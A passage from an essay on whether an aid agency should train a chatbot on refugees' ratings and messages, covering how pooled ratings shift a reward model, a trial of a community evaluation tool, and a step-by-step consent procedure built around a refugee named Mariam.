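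However, adding dependent people's ratings to a large pool may do little for them. Suppose that most users value a long answer full of links 1 point more than a short one, while people in camps, who pay for data by the megabyte, value it 2 points less. (These numbers are invented.) By the formula above, with β = 1, most users pick the long answer 73% of the time and people in camps pick it 12% of the time. If one rating in ten comes from a camp, the long answer wins 67% of all comparisons, and a reward model that fits one score difference for everyone will favour it by 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 without the camps' ratings. The short answer scores higher only when camps supply more than about 38% of the ratings.

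So people in camps could give up their privacy and still get long answers. A separate model for the camp or a simple instruction to keep answers short would serve them much better.

This reply is limited because real reward models also take the question as input. If people in camps ask about ration cards in a language few other users speak, a model can learn a separate standard for those questions, so a fairly small number of ratings could matter a great deal. The objection is strongest for small languages and for knowledge that exists only in the camp.

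Developers can also learn from people without training on their data. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for communities that want to evaluate a chatbot by their own standards. After a conversation with ChatGPT, a person opens a short form in the browser. She describes the conversation, what she wanted from it and how it went. She also gives a score from 1 to 5 and shares a link to the transcript. She needs no account and can delete her reports.

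In a two-week trial, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, 194 of them usable. The average score was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of the conversations (23%), the students' notes or scores showed that they hadn't got what they wanted. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and found about a tenth of the content inaccurate, but still gave the conversation a 4. Conversations with follow-ups failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single questions, so a developer who treated long conversations as a sign of interest would have been wrong.

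These students could safely have given ChatGPT a 1, and their scores still hid many of the failures. An agency should expect scores from people who depend on it to hide more. Asking people what happened is likely to work better than asking them for a score. Mariam may feel she has to call an answer helpful, but whether she went on the right day and came home with rice is a fact the agency can often check against its own distribution records.

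The tool would need a lot of adapting for use in a camp. It requires a web browser and a shareable link, which many people there won't have. The researchers wrote the form themselves, although they say that a community should decide what to measure. The students chose which conversations to report, so 23% isn't the failure rate for all their conversations. Their reward was a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of less than $12 each for two weeks, which would be poor pay for a refugee doing the same work. Ojewale and colleagues also don't settle who owns the reports or who has to act on them. An agency that collected reports and changed nothing would have wasted people's time, and one that passed the transcripts to its vendor for training would recreate the original consent problem.

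Even so, evaluation answers much of the objection. People in the camp can say where the assistant fails, and developers can fix it by correcting documents, changing instructions or hiring speakers of the language. That may not be enough for a language with hardly any speakers outside the camp. In that case, the agency should first make it safe to refuse, then ask people in the camp whether it may use their data. If it ruled out their data permanently, it would be deciding for them that their privacy matters more than an assistant they can understand.

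### Mariam's case, step by step

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. Some steps come from existing guidance and research, while the other steps and the overall order are inferences.

1. **Find out where the messages go now.** The agency checks whether anyone has opted in to training, what the thumbs buttons send to the vendor, and whether staff use personal accounts. It switches off any training it finds. The SAFE AI framework supplies the advice to settle ownership of training data in the contract. The checks on buttons and accounts are inferences from the companies' policies.

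2. **Try to fix the assistant without personal data.** Staff correct the documents it relies on and write clearer instructions. If the answers are now good enough, the agency stops here. The Red Cross handbook requires organisations to show that they need the data they use under several legal bases, and stretching that test to cover training is an inference.

3. **Write down what ratings may not change.** The agency and the camp's representatives agree on standards for the assistant. The idea of standards for a role comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The particular rule that it must always mention appeals is an inference.

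4. **Make refusal safe.** Everyone gets the same food and the same assistant whatever they answer, and a staffed help desk stays open. Chokshi and colleagues recommend similar care for patients who decline research, and Microsoft shows that a company can separate service from training. The help desk is an inference from Kingori's work on empty choices.

5. **Pay people elsewhere to rate answers.** The Belmont commission's warning about people who are easy to recruit supports this, but it didn't have chatbots in mind. Using settled refugees and former aid workers is an inference.

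6. **Have an independent body ask the camp what is left.** It pays people and asks mainly what happened after they followed the assistant's advice. Linking conversations to outcomes comes from Ojewale and colleagues. Keeping the collectors independent of the agency follows from the evidence on fear, and no study has measured how well it would work for chatbot ratings.

7. **Ask Mariam.** If the agency still needs more, it asks her separately about her ratings and her messages, and leaves both out unless she says yes. King and colleagues recommend opting in, and EU law expects separate consent for separate purposes. Limiting the request to the agency's own assistant is an inference from the rule that new uses should fit the original purpose.

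8. **Wait before training.** The agency announces a date, reminds people that they can change their minds, and takes out anyone who does. SAFE AI calls for a way to withdraw without penalty, and Anthropic's policy shows why withdrawal has to come early. Three months is a guess.

9. **Turn down the vendor's general model.** The agency doesn't pass on messages for products that serve other customers, even if Mariam presses yes. This is an inference from the handbook's doubts about such consent, and it is the step that people could most reasonably dispute, because some refugees would be happy to help.

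Her question about the cough would probably not get past the second step, because nurses can write better advice about coughs than a model could learn from worried parents' messages, and they can do it right away. Her rating of the answer about rice might reach the sixth step, where a collector who has nothing to do with the ration list would ask whether she found the right place on the right day.
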